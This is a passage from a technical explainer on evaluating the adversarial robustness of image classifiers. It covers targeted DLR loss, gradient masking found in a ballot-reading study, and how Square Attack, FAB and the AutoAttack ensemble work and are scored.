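Targeted DLR = −(s₁ − sₜ) / (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores)

The denominator had to change because the original could cancel the numerator. If class 1 has the highest score and the target has the third-highest, the numerator s₁ − sₜ equals the original denominator. The loss would then be −1 wherever that ranking held, so its gradient would be zero.

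Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, use a small example to explain why targeting each wrong class can work better than random restarts. The input is a single number, the model is linear, and there are two wrong classes, A and B. Within the allowed range, B overtakes the correct class if the input decreases far enough, while A gains on the correct class as the input increases but never overtakes it. The margin loss depends on whichever wrong class has the higher score, so an attack that starts in the upper half of the range increases the input, reaches the upper limit and fails. A random start has a 50% chance of success, so two starts succeed 75% of the time. Aiming one run at A and one at B always succeeds, because the run aimed at B decreases the input from any starting point.

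They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error existed, two targeted runs always found it, while ordinary PGD with two restarts found it 96.16% of the time. The restarts always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but only 92.39% of the time when just one was. A good classifier has few reachable wrong classes, so restarts are least reliable on the models that look most robust.

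For linear models, Gowal and colleagues prove that one targeted run per wrong class always finds the best attack if the allowed set is convex, as it is for l∞ and l2 limits. The proof does not extend to deep networks in general, and they construct examples in which ordinary PGD is better. They expect targeting to work well when the network is nearly linear within the allowed set.

Croce and Hein's results mostly bear this out. They compared APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, with five random restarts, against nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack left lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 12.5 percentage points. Robust accuracy fell from 46.03% to 44.28% on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues. On an ImageNet model it fell from 32.0% to 27.7%, even though nine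 targets cover fewer than 1% of the 1,000 classes. The exception was a defence that makes the classifier discontinuous, where following any gradient is unreliable.

This comparison was not quite fair, because nine runs use 80% more iterations than five. But the extra computation probably explains little of the difference, since Doldo and colleagues gained very little from extra restarts. Gowal and colleagues compared the methods under equal budgets and still found targeted attacks stronger on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their targeted attack alone reduced the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model to 44.03%, almost the same as AutoAttack's later result.

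On MNIST, the untargeted attack was better on six of nine models, by up to 1.4 points, and the two attacks tied on one. Croce and Hein do not explain why. The most likely cause is the larger allowed change, which is 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST and about 0.03 for CIFAR-10. A network is less likely to be nearly linear over a region ten times as wide, so varying the starting point may help more than varying the target. This fits a result from Gowal and colleagues, in which carefully tuned ordinary PGD left the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues with 88.21% accuracy and the targeted attack left it with 88.36%. Croce and Hein still kept the targeted version in AutoAttack, because Square Attack was stronger than both on MNIST.

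### Two classes: the ballot study

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs at least four. A classifier with only two classes can still have vanishing gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found this problem when studying whether machine learning could safely read marks on American ballots. Its classifiers take a small image of a bubble and classify it as marked or empty. An attacker who controls the printing could add a faint pattern that makes an empty bubble register as a vote.

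Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model, from a linear classifier to large vision transformers, none with any defence against adversarial examples. One training set contained only blank and filled bubbles, and the other also included artificial borderline marks. They tested each attack on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that the model had classified correctly, raising ε in steps from 4/255 to 255/255.

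The largest limit puts no real restriction on the attacker, who can replace a blank bubble with a filled one. A working attack must therefore reduce robust accuracy to 0%. With cross-entropy, APGD failed to do so on three of the six kinds of model:

| Model | Training images | Robust accuracy at ε = 255/255, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy at ε = 255/255, modified DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Blank and filled | 100% | 0% |
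| ResNet-20 | With borderline marks | 64.4% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | Blank and filled | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN | With borderline marks | 50.0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Blank and filled | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | With borderline marks | 45.3% | 0% |

The linear classifier and the two transformers fell to 0% robust accuracy with either loss. With cross-entropy, the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. This is another warning sign, because a larger limit can only give an attacker more options. With the modified loss, the network's robust accuracy was 0% at both limits.

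Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to the final softmax. For one marked image, the ResNet-20's two scores were 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it came out as zero, and so did the whole gradient. The probability became zero at a score gap of 98, slightly below the theoretical limit of 103, because single precision can't represent numbers this small at full accuracy. A similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. In a separate check on the SimpleCNN trained on blank and filled bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones, which matches the 50% in the table.

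Their modified loss drops DLR's denominator, which leaves the margin loss. No fully scale-free loss could have worked for two classes. A loss that doesn't change when a constant is added to both scores, or when both are multiplied by a positive constant, can depend only on which score is higher, so it gives the attack no gradient to follow. The margin loss is still sensitive to scale in principle, but it worked on all the ballot models.

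Changing the loss did not sharply reduce every model's accuracy. The ResNet-20 trained on blank and filled bubbles kept 100% accuracy at ε = 8/255 under both losses. At every larger limit it still kept 100% under cross-entropy, but its accuracy was 92.1% at 32/255 under the modified loss, so the cross-entropy results could not show where the model's resistance ended. Mahmood and colleagues believed they were the first to see masking in undefended classifiers, but *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* had reported similar failures in 2020, so the problem is probably not limited to ballots.

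### When cross-entropy is still the better choice

Cross-entropy has an advantage on randomised defences, where an adversarial example that only just crosses the decision boundary on one run may fail on the next. Maximising cross-entropy lowers the model's confidence in the correct class, so the error is more likely to persist. In all nine results that Croce and Hein report on randomised defences, cross-entropy reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 5.4 points more than untargeted DLR. Six of the nine come from three variants of one design, for which they reused the same adversarial examples, so the evidence is weaker than nine independent results would be. They still considered it strong enough to keep an untargeted cross-entropy attack in AutoAttack.

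Cross-entropy can be the better choice when an evaluator has time for only one untargeted attack. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, APGD with five restarts lowered accuracy about 1.5 percentage points further with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared the losses on 29 of the most robust published models. With ordinary PGD, untargeted DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models, but cross-entropy was stronger on eight of the 11 ImageNet models.

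Cross-entropy's advantage rarely holds against targeted DLR. On Croce and Hein's 49 deterministic models, a single cross-entropy run beat the nine targeted runs only once, by 0.04 points, and tied with them once. The single run takes about a ninth of the compute, so it remains useful as a quick first test if the evaluator checks for zero gradients.

Since the best untargeted loss varies from model to model, some researchers combine losses. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, switch between losses during a single run of 100 iterations. The alternating attack was stronger than PGD with any one of the losses on all 25 robust models they tested. They found that switching makes the attack visit more widely separated images, so it is less likely to settle near a poor local maximum.

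Xie and colleagues instead maximise the highest wrong probability minus the correct one. The gradient of this probability margin is a weighted sum of the gradients of untargeted and targeted cross-entropy. Attacks using this loss left all 29 of their models less accurate than attacks using cross-entropy, margin or DLR, by up to 1.6 points compared with the best of the three. But all 29 models were adversarially trained, and the loss still depends on softmax probabilities, so at the scores (120, 5, 0) its gradient is zero in single precision, as is cross-entropy's.

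## Searching without gradients: how Square Attack works

A better loss can restore a gradient lost to rounding, but it doesn't help when the model's output changes only in steps or when its gradients lead away from the inputs it misclassifies. Square Attack avoids both problems because it never computes a gradient. It changes a random square patch of the image, runs the model, and keeps the change if the margin falls. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for attackers who can query a model but can't inspect it. On ImageNet models, it needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier query-based l∞ attack.

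### Random search

Square Attack is a form of random search, one of the simplest ways to optimise anything. The attack stores the best image found so far, x̂, and at each step draws a random change δ. It forms the candidate z = Π(x̂ + δ), where Π again returns the image to the allowed set, and then compares margins:

x̂ ← z if m(z) < m(x̂); otherwise x̂ stays the same

Here m is the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Each step takes one query, and the attack uses only which of the two margins is smaller. Multiplying all the scores by 100 therefore doesn't affect the attack, but it can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero.

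Square Attack also succeeds against Goodfellow's staircase. In the earlier example, PGD stayed at 0.43 because the slope there was zero. Square Attack moves values straight to the ends of their ranges, here 0.23 and 0.63, and 0.63 causes an error.

Choosing which changes to propose is the main difficulty, because most random changes barely affect the scores. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) point out that Square Attack's performance depends heavily on how it picks the size, colour and position of each square.

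### One run of the l∞ version

The attack library Torchattacks includes a version of Square Attack based on the AutoAttack code. Under an l∞ limit, it works as follows:

1. For every column of the image and every colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and add it to the whole column. This covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Run the model and record the margin.
2. Look up the current side length s and choose a random position for an s × s square.
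3. Choose a random sign for each colour channel, and add 2ε with that sign to every pixel of the square in that channel. Three channels give eight possible colours.
4. Clip every value to within ε of the original image and to the valid range.
5. Run the model. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far or if the model misclassifies it.
6. Stop if the model misclassifies the image. Otherwise return to step 2 until the queries run out.

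The change in step 3 is 2ε because the values are already at the ends of their ranges. Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and a red value that was originally 100 is now 92. Adding 16 takes it to 108, the other end. If the value is already 108, adding 16 gives 124, which clipping reduces to 108. Both cases end at 108, so the new square's colour replaces whatever was there.

The code draws each square's position from a range that is one too short, so no square reaches the bottom row or the right-hand column, and these keep their original stripes. This probably makes little difference.

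### The size of the square

The squares start large and shrink. If p is the fraction of pixels to change and w is the width of the image, the side is √(p · w²), rounded to the nearest whole number. AutoAttack starts with p = 0.8. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.8 × 32² is 819.2, and its square root is 28.6, so the first squares are 29 pixels wide. The attack then halves p at fixed points, which divides the side by about 1.4 each time:

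| Proposals, counted from 0 | p | Side | Pixels in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.8 | 29 | 841 |
| 11–50 | 0.4 | 20 | 400 |
| 51–200 | 0.2 | 14 | 196 |
| 201–500 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 501–1,000 | 0.05 | 7 | 49 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.025 | 5 | 25 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.0125 | 4 | 16 |
| 4,001–4,999 | 0.00625 | 3 | 9 |

The schedule was made for 10,000 queries, and Croce and Hein kept it unchanged although AutoAttack allows only 5,000. The attack therefore ends with squares 3 pixels wide, while the full 10,000 queries would have reduced them to 2 pixels and then to single pixels. Published descriptions of the schedule often leave out the halving at query 500, without which the attack would end with squares 4 pixels wide.

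Torchattacks has the same default budget of 5,000 queries but compresses the whole schedule into it, so roughly the last 1,000 queries change single pixels. So two evaluators can both run "Square Attack with 5,000 queries" on the same model but use different attacks.

How much the schedule matters depends on the model. In *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, Wang (2022) tried two other schedules on three undefended ImageNet networks, and the failure rate changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The original attack needed only 32 to 218 queries on average on these networks, so it had usually succeeded before the later halvings. Placing several squares at once didn't help either. With 16 squares per query instead of one, the average number of queries on an Inception-v3 network rose from 218 to 431.

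Square Attack uses much more of its query budget on robust models, and Yatsura and colleagues found more room for improvement there. They replaced the fixed schedule for the square's side length with a small neural network, which sets the length from the number of queries so far and the share of recent proposals that lowered the margin. A second network chooses the colour. They trained both networks on a single robust CIFAR-10 model, using its gradients, and then attacked other models without gradients. The learned schedules lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 models by up to 5.6 percentage points more than the hand-made ones. APGD similarly adjusts its step size to recent progress. The result means that the standard Square Attack can miss a fair number of errors within its budget.

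### The l2 version

Under an l2 limit, a larger change in one place requires a smaller one elsewhere. The attack starts by covering the image with a grid of tiles, five by five for CIFAR-10. Each tile has a bright half and a dark half, with the strongest change near the middle of each half. The attack then scales the whole pattern to an l2 norm of ε.

At each step, the attack picks two random windows of equal size. It erases the change in one and uses the freed length to add a new two-halved pattern to the existing change in the other. As before, it keeps the result only if the margin falls or the model makes an error. The attack gradually moves the allowed change to the parts of the image where it lowers the margin most.

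### Why squares of a single colour

The l∞ attack uses only the ends of each range because, as in the linear model, the input changes that most affect a nearly linear network lie at the corners of the allowed set. Several earlier black-box attacks also searched only the corners, because successful l∞ changes are usually found there.

The argument for squares comes from the structure of convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small filters over the image, and each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter. Suppose the attack may change 100 pixels of a 32 × 32 image and the filters are 3 × 3. If the pixels are scattered at random, a filter covers fewer than one of them on average. If they form a 10 × 10 square, there are 64 positions where all nine pixels under the filter change. A 5 × 20 rectangle gives 54 such positions, and a 4 × 25 rectangle gives 46.

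The single sign matters for a similar reason. If a filter weights its nine pixels equally, nine changes of one unit each add up to nine when they share a sign, but typically to about three when their signs are random. A filter that detects edges responds only at the border of the square, because its weights sum to zero. Squares are therefore a good guess for convolutional networks, but not necessarily the best choice for every model.

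The developers' ablation, in which they changed one design choice at a time, supports the guess. The attack needed 401 queries on average with scattered pixels and independent signs, but only 73 with squares and one sign per channel.

The Square Attack paper also proves a convergence result, but for a different version of the attack. The proof assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the size of the change, and squares in which every pixel value has its own random sign. Under those conditions, the search gets ever closer, on average, to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof fails for squares of one colour. If the gradient alternates in sign like a chessboard, its effects cancel exactly inside a square with an even side, so such squares can't make progress by following the slope. The version with the guarantee was also slower in practice. Even that version may not find an error, because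 on a model with masked gradients, the point with zero gradient may be the original image.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many other score-based attacks estimate the gradient and then follow it to increase the loss, as PGD does. They estimate it with finite differences, by moving the image slightly in a direction v and then in the opposite direction, and comparing the losses.

slope along v ≈ ( L(x + hv) − L(x − hv) ) / 2h

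Measuring the slope for each pixel value separately takes two queries per value. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 6,144 queries for one gradient, more than Square Attack's whole query budget in AutoAttack. Practical attacks measure the slope along random directions that change all the pixels at once and average the results, which takes fewer queries but gives a noisy estimate.

Wang compared Square Attack with three attacks that estimate the gradient, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Natural evolution strategies (NES) averages over random directions. ZO-signSGD keeps only the sign of each value in the estimated gradient. Bandits reuses information from earlier steps and exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

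| Attack | Failures: Inception-v3 | Failures: ResNet-50 | Failures: VGG-16 | Average queries, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 13.2% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 1,763; 1,335; 918 |
| ZO-signSGD | 10.6% | 7.8% | 2.2% | 927; 887; 687 |
| Bandits | 8.4% | 3.4% | 4.6% | 1,339; 854; 596 |
| Square Attack | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 217; 78; 31 |

These networks had no defence, so the comparison measures efficiency, not the ability to get past masking. Finite differences can sometimes get past masking if the spacing h is wide enough. On the staircase, with the input at 0.43 and h = 0.01, the model rounds both 0.42 and 0.44 up to 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. With h = 0.08, it rounds 0.35 up to 0.4 and 0.51 up to 0.6, so the estimate is 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, which at least has the right sign. But the evaluator has to choose h, and a value that works well on one model may be useless on another.

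### Attacks that use only the label, or another model

Decision-based attacks receive even less information, only the predicted label. Near the original image, almost every small change leaves the label the same, so the label doesn't show which changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. These attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move along the decision boundary towards the original. Each query shows only whether the model still makes the error, so they tend to need many more queries. RamBo, one of the stronger decision-based attacks, barely affected an undefended network in 2,500 queries, even with an l2 limit of 1.5.

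An evaluator who has the model can read its scores and usually has little reason to discard them, unless they are uninformative. If a system returns only rounded probabilities, for example, a confident model may return 1, 0 and 0 for every image that Square Attack tries. The margin then stays at 1 whether or not a change is useful, so it can't guide the search. A label-based attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use the scores.

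A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target. It needs no scores or gradients from the target, and it exposed the gradient masking in thermometer encoding. But Yatsura and colleagues note that it works much less well when the two models are not similar, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness.

### What Square Attack finds when gradients fail

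Two training methods from 2018 made the loss difficult to climb without removing its gradient. Clean logit pairing trains a model to give similar scores to randomly paired images, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that both can leave the loss with many separate peaks, most of them too low to produce an error. They tested MNIST models at an l∞ limit of 76.5 brightness levels, or 0.3 of the range:

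| Attack | Robust accuracy, clean logit pairing | Robust accuracy, logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps of 2.55 levels, one start | 62.4% | 70.6% |
| SPSA, one start | 44.8% | 54.1% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 levels, one start | 29.1% | 39.0% |
| PGD, 200 steps of 50 levels, 10,000 starts | 4.1% | 5.0% |

SPSA estimates the gradient by finite differences along random directions. Even with at least 1.6 million model evaluations per image, it beat PGD with default settings but not PGD with larger steps. A more accurate gradient estimate helps little when following the gradient leads to a poor local maximum of the loss.

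PGD eventually found almost all the errors, but only with 10,000 starts of 200 steps each, or two million gradient steps for an image on which every start failed. Square Attack reduced both MNIST models to below 10% accuracy with fewer restarts. Its early squares cover most of the image and always move pixel values to the ends of their allowed ranges, so it can jump between distant parts of the allowed set instead of climbing to the nearest local maximum of the loss.

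The developers saw an even larger gap when they took MNIST models trained against l∞ attacks and tested them under an l2 limit of 2.5. PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, and Square Attack left 2.4%. An evaluator with only the PGD result could have concluded that l∞ training also gives substantial protection under l2. One probable cause is that robust MNIST networks learn to treat pixels as either black or white. Mądry and colleagues found filters in their MNIST network that act as brightness thresholds, which flatten the gradient much as rounding does.

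Square Attack also made its largest contribution to AutoAttack on MNIST. Croce and Hein tested nine MNIST models under l∞. Square Attack gave the lowest accuracy of the four attacks on eight of them and tied at 0% on the ninth. On those eight, accuracy under Square Attack was 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than under the best gradient attack. The largest difference was on a model by Jang and colleagues, where targeted APGD left 93.56% accuracy and Square Attack left 88.00%.

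Gradient attacks can lower accuracy on MNIST as far as Square Attack does, but they need more computation than most evaluators would use. On the model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy and APGD 90.57%, but the carefully tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues had already reached 88.21%. Square Attack came within half a point of that result with fixed settings and a single run. Mosbach and colleagues also needed a heavy search on their own adversarially trained MNIST model, where 10,000 restarts lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 88.0%.

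### A black-box attack in a white-box test

Square Attack is a valid test even when the threat model allows full access to the weights, which it ignores. A white-box attacker can also run the model and read its scores, so they could find any error that Square Attack finds. Access to the weights helps only if the attack can use them, and a gradient attack can't when the gradients are misleading.

On 17 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below the figure reported in the defence's own paper. The 17 included all nine MNIST models and eight of the other 40. Most of those papers had relied on PGD or weaker gradient attacks.

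On models with useful gradients, Square Attack is clearly weaker. It left the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with 53.10% accuracy, almost nine points more than targeted APGD. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model under l∞, it left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 27.7% for targeted APGD. This is because one backward pass gives a direction for every pixel value, while one Square Attack query tests a single patch. Larger images widen the gap because there are more places and colours to try.

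More recent models show the same contrast. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues added AutoAttack's attacks one at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three robust models without masking, Square Attack found essentially no errors that the gradient attacks had missed, and it roughly doubled the running time. On a fourth model, which used the k-winners-take-all defence and had masked gradients, it raised the share of successful attacks by about ten percentage points. Melis and colleagues conclude that evaluators can leave Square Attack out for standard robust models but should keep it where they suspect masking. However, masking can also appear by accident, as it did in the TRADES models of Li and colleagues, so evaluators who have no reason to suspect it may need the test most.

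Random outputs are a more serious problem for Square Attack, because it compares each new margin with the lowest it has recorded, and on a randomised model both readings contain noise. Suppose the true margin is 2.0, but the attack gets a noisy reading of 1.5 and stores it. A later change that lowers the true margin to 1.8 will usually give a reading above 1.5, so the attack rejects it. The longer the attack runs, the more likely it is to store an unusually low reading and get stuck.

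Croce and Hein reduced the noise by averaging each comparison over 20 runs of the model. Because this takes much more computation, they cut the attack to 1,000 steps. On one randomised CIFAR-10 defence with 82.39% ordinary accuracy, Square Attack lowered accuracy only to 78.61%, while APGD on cross-entropy, which averaged 20 gradients per step, lowered it to 48.81%. The smaller number of steps probably explains part of this 30-point gap, but the gap is more than three times the one on the model of Mądry and colleagues. Square Attack fails almost completely against some randomised ensembles of networks, so high accuracy under it is weak evidence of robustness when the model's outputs are random.

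## Combining the attacks: order, cost and the worst case for each image

Square Attack was the strongest attack on most MNIST models and the weakest on most CIFAR-10 models. An evaluator often can't tell in advance which attack will work best on a new model. AutoAttack therefore runs two versions of APGD, FAB and Square Attack, and counts the model as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

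### FAB: the smallest change that causes an error

APGD and Square Attack search within a limit ε that the evaluator has chosen. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the nearest misclassified image at any distance, and the evaluator then checks whether that distance is within ε. Croce and Hein introduced the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Let x be the original image and xₖ the current one, which starts at x. Each iteration has five steps:

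1. Treat every class score as a linear function of the pixel values near xₖ. The decision boundary between the correct class and each wrong class then becomes flat (a hyperplane).
2. Compute the distance from xₖ to each hyperplane and choose the nearest.
3. Find the closest point on that hyperplane with valid pixel values, once starting from xₖ and once from x. Call these two moves δₖ and δ₀.
4. Combine the two results, with most of the weight on the first, to get the next image.
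5. Run the model on the new image. If it makes an error, save the image if it is the closest to x so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards x before the next iteration.

Under an l∞ limit, the distance in step 2 to the boundary with class j is

distance = |sⱼ − s₁| / (sum of the absolute values in ∇sⱼ − ∇s₁)

where class 1 is correct. Suppose class 2 trails the correct class by 4 and class 3 trails it by 2. If the sums in the denominator are 8 and 1, the boundary with class 2 is 0.5 brightness levels away and the boundary with class 3 is 2 levels away. FAB moves towards class 2, although class 3 has the higher score and the margin loss would favour it. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so the attack avoids the scaling problem of cross-entropy.

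The combination in step 4 is

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xₖ + 1.05 δₖ) + α(x + 1.05 δ₀)

followed by clipping to valid pixel values. The factor 1.05 carries the image slightly past the hyperplane, which helps it cross the true boundary. The second term pulls the image back towards the original. Its weight α is the length of δₖ divided by the combined length of δₖ and δ₀, up to a maximum of 0.1. If the current image is 0.5 levels from the hyperplane and the original is 7.5 levels from it, α is 0.0625. The weight shrinks near the boundary because the linear approximation is most accurate around the current image.

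After the last iteration, FAB runs the model three more times to search the line between its best adversarial example and the original image for a closer image that the model misclassifies.

Like FAB, the older attack DeepFool projects onto a linearised decision boundary, but it doesn't bias its steps towards the original image, and it stops at the first misclassification. Croce and Hein compared the two under l∞ on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, at five perturbation limits each. Average robust accuracy was 58.81% under DeepFool and 45.47% under FAB with 100 restarts.

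### How this differs from maximising a loss

Suppose ε is 8 levels and an image has two regions of errors nearby, one 7 levels away and the other 12. The loss rises more steeply towards the farther one. PGD may follow the steeper slope, reach the edge of the allowed set at 8 levels and stay there. FAB can continue to 12 levels and find an error that is too far away to count. It then steps back and recalculates the nearest boundary, and over many iterations it may follow the boundary to the closer region. PGD can't take this route because the projection returns it to the allowed set at every step. FAB isn't guaranteed to find the closer region either, but it is likely to fail on different images from PGD.

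Because FAB records a distance for each image, one run gives robust accuracy at every ε, while PGD needs a new run for each ε. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five values of ε, with 100 restarts for both attacks, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900 seconds.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB was slightly stronger under l∞ than PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which left an average robust accuracy of 46.07%. Under l2, the averages were 35.57% for FAB and 44.94% for PGD, a gap partly caused by gradient masking in one MNIST model. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was stronger by about one percentage point under l∞ and 1.5 points under l2.

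The attack has two weaknesses that matter in an ensemble. It still depends on gradients, and it found no errors on one defence with discontinuous outputs. It also returns images that barely cross the boundary, so a small random variation in the model can undo the error.

FAB's original form needs the gradient of every class score at each iteration. This is manageable for ten classes but takes a great deal of computation for ImageNet's 1,000. AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which works on the boundary with one wrong class at a time and counts any misclassification it finds.

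### What the standard version runs

The standard version of AutoAttack has a fixed order and fixed settings. The evaluator supplies the model, the images and the threat model, and has nothing to tune. The cost of an attack is easiest to compare in forward and backward passes through the model. This is the bill for an image on which every attack fails:

| Order | Attack | Runs | Passes in each run | Total passes |
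|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD on cross-entropy | 1 | 100 forward, 100 backward | 200 |
| 2 | APGD on targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 forward, 100 backward | 1,800 |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9, one per target class | 200 forward, 100 backward | 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 forward | 5,000 |
| | All four | | | 9,700 |

FAB's final searches add another 27 passes. More than half of the total goes to Square Attack and only 2% to the first attack.

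Most evaluations need less computation than this per image, because each attack receives only the images that survived the earlier ones. A slightly modified copy of the code on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and software, first runs the model on the unaltered images and drops those the model already misclassifies. It then runs the attacks in turn, dropping every image on which an attack succeeds, until no attacks or no images are left. Each attack starts again from the original image, so it doesn't build on an earlier attack that nearly succeeded.

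Melis and colleagues measured an average of 6,683 passes per image on a CIFAR-10 model where 67.8% of the images survived every attack. This agrees well with the table, since the surviving images contribute 67.8% of 9,727, or 6,595, and the other images account for the rest.

The order of the attacks affects how much computation is needed but, apart from random variation, not the final accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack runs last and receives at most 4,428 of the 10,000 test images. If it ran first, it would receive 8,714 and use its full 5,000 queries on each of 5,310 of them.

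### The plus and rand versions

The documentation of the code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), describes two other versions for l∞ and l2 limits.

| Version | Attacks | Passes for an image that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The four attacks above | 9,700 |
| Plus | The same four, with five runs of APGD on cross-entropy instead of one, and five runs each of untargeted APGD on DLR and untargeted FAB | At least 13,000 |
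| Rand | APGD on cross-entropy and on untargeted DLR, with 20 gradients averaged at each step | 8,000 |

The rand version of AutoAttack is for models with random outputs. It leaves out FAB, whose examples lie too close to the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which works poorly with noise. When "robust accuracy under AutoAttack" is measured with the rand version, it therefore comes from two closely related gradient attacks, which are less varied than the standard ensemble.

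The plus version seems to add little, at least for the ImageNet model that Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. That model had 51.58% robust accuracy under the standard version. The extra attacks raised the success rate by 0.08 percentage points and took more than five times the computation. Much of the added computation probably came from untargeted FAB, which needs a gradient for each of the 1,000 classes. Doubling the iterations of the standard version's three gradient-based attacks, from 100 to 200, added only 0.02 points.

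The name AutoAttack also refers to an earlier ensemble. Until August 2020, the standard version used untargeted forms of FAB and of APGD with the DLR loss, so results from before then may not be comparable with later ones.

### Counting the worst case for each image

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks, A, B and C, on the same ten images. A cross marks each image on which an attack causes an error:

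| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | | 50% |
| B | × | × | × | × | | × | | | | | 50% |
| C | × | × | | | | | × | | | | 70% |
| Any of the three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 30% |

The model keeps the right answer under all three attacks on images 8, 9 and 10 only, so its robust accuracy is 30%. This is the worst-case count:

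robust accuracy = (images that the model classifies correctly under every attack) / (all test images)

The per-image worst case is the right count for a white-box threat model because a real attacker could run all three attacks on an image and use whichever worked. The lowest of the three accuracies, 50%, applies to an attacker who must choose a single attack for the whole test set. Their average, about 57%, does not correspond to any attacker.

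An evaluator has to record which images each attack breaks, because the three separate accuracies don't determine the combined accuracy. If B and C had succeeded only on images that A also broke, the combined accuracy would have been 50%. With as little overlap as possible, the attacks would have broken all ten images, leaving it at 0%.

C is by far the weakest attack on its own, but it adds as much to the other two as A or B does, because each attack breaks one image that the others miss. Only A breaks image 5, only B breaks image 6, and only C breaks image 7.

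A sequential run hides this. In the order A, B, C, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, then 40%, then 30%. In the order C, A, B, it falls to 70%, then 40%, then 30%. B appears to break only one image in either order, although it can break five. To compare the attacks, an evaluator has to run each one on the full test set, which AutoAttack's code offers as a separate, slower option.

A randomised model may classify the same image correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Counting any single error as a success would exaggerate the attack's strength, because repeated runs give the model more chances to fail by luck. For each image, Croce and Hein chose the adversarial example that the model misclassified most often in five runs, then averaged the model's accuracy on the chosen examples.

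### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the same 49 deterministic models they had used to compare losses and step sizes. They compared the results with the robust accuracy reported in each defence's paper.

| Result under AutoAttack | Models, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Lower than the published accuracy | 48 |
| Lower by more than 10 percentage points | 13 |
| Lower by more than 30 percentage points | 8 |

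The median reduction was about four points, but a substantial minority of the published figures were badly wrong. AutoAttack did worse than the published evaluation on only one model, by 0.03 points. That evaluation had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or about 72,000 passes for an image that survives, which is more than seven times AutoAttack's total.

The nine results for randomised defences were also all below the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

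Some published figures came from a subset of the test images, and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few models. These differences in setup may explain small gaps between the figures, but not gaps of 30 points. The comparison shows that AutoAttack's figures are closer to the true robust accuracy than most of the earlier ones, but not that they are close to it.

### What each attack adds for its cost

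On its own, targeted APGD gave a lower accuracy than the published one for 45 of the 49 models, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack.

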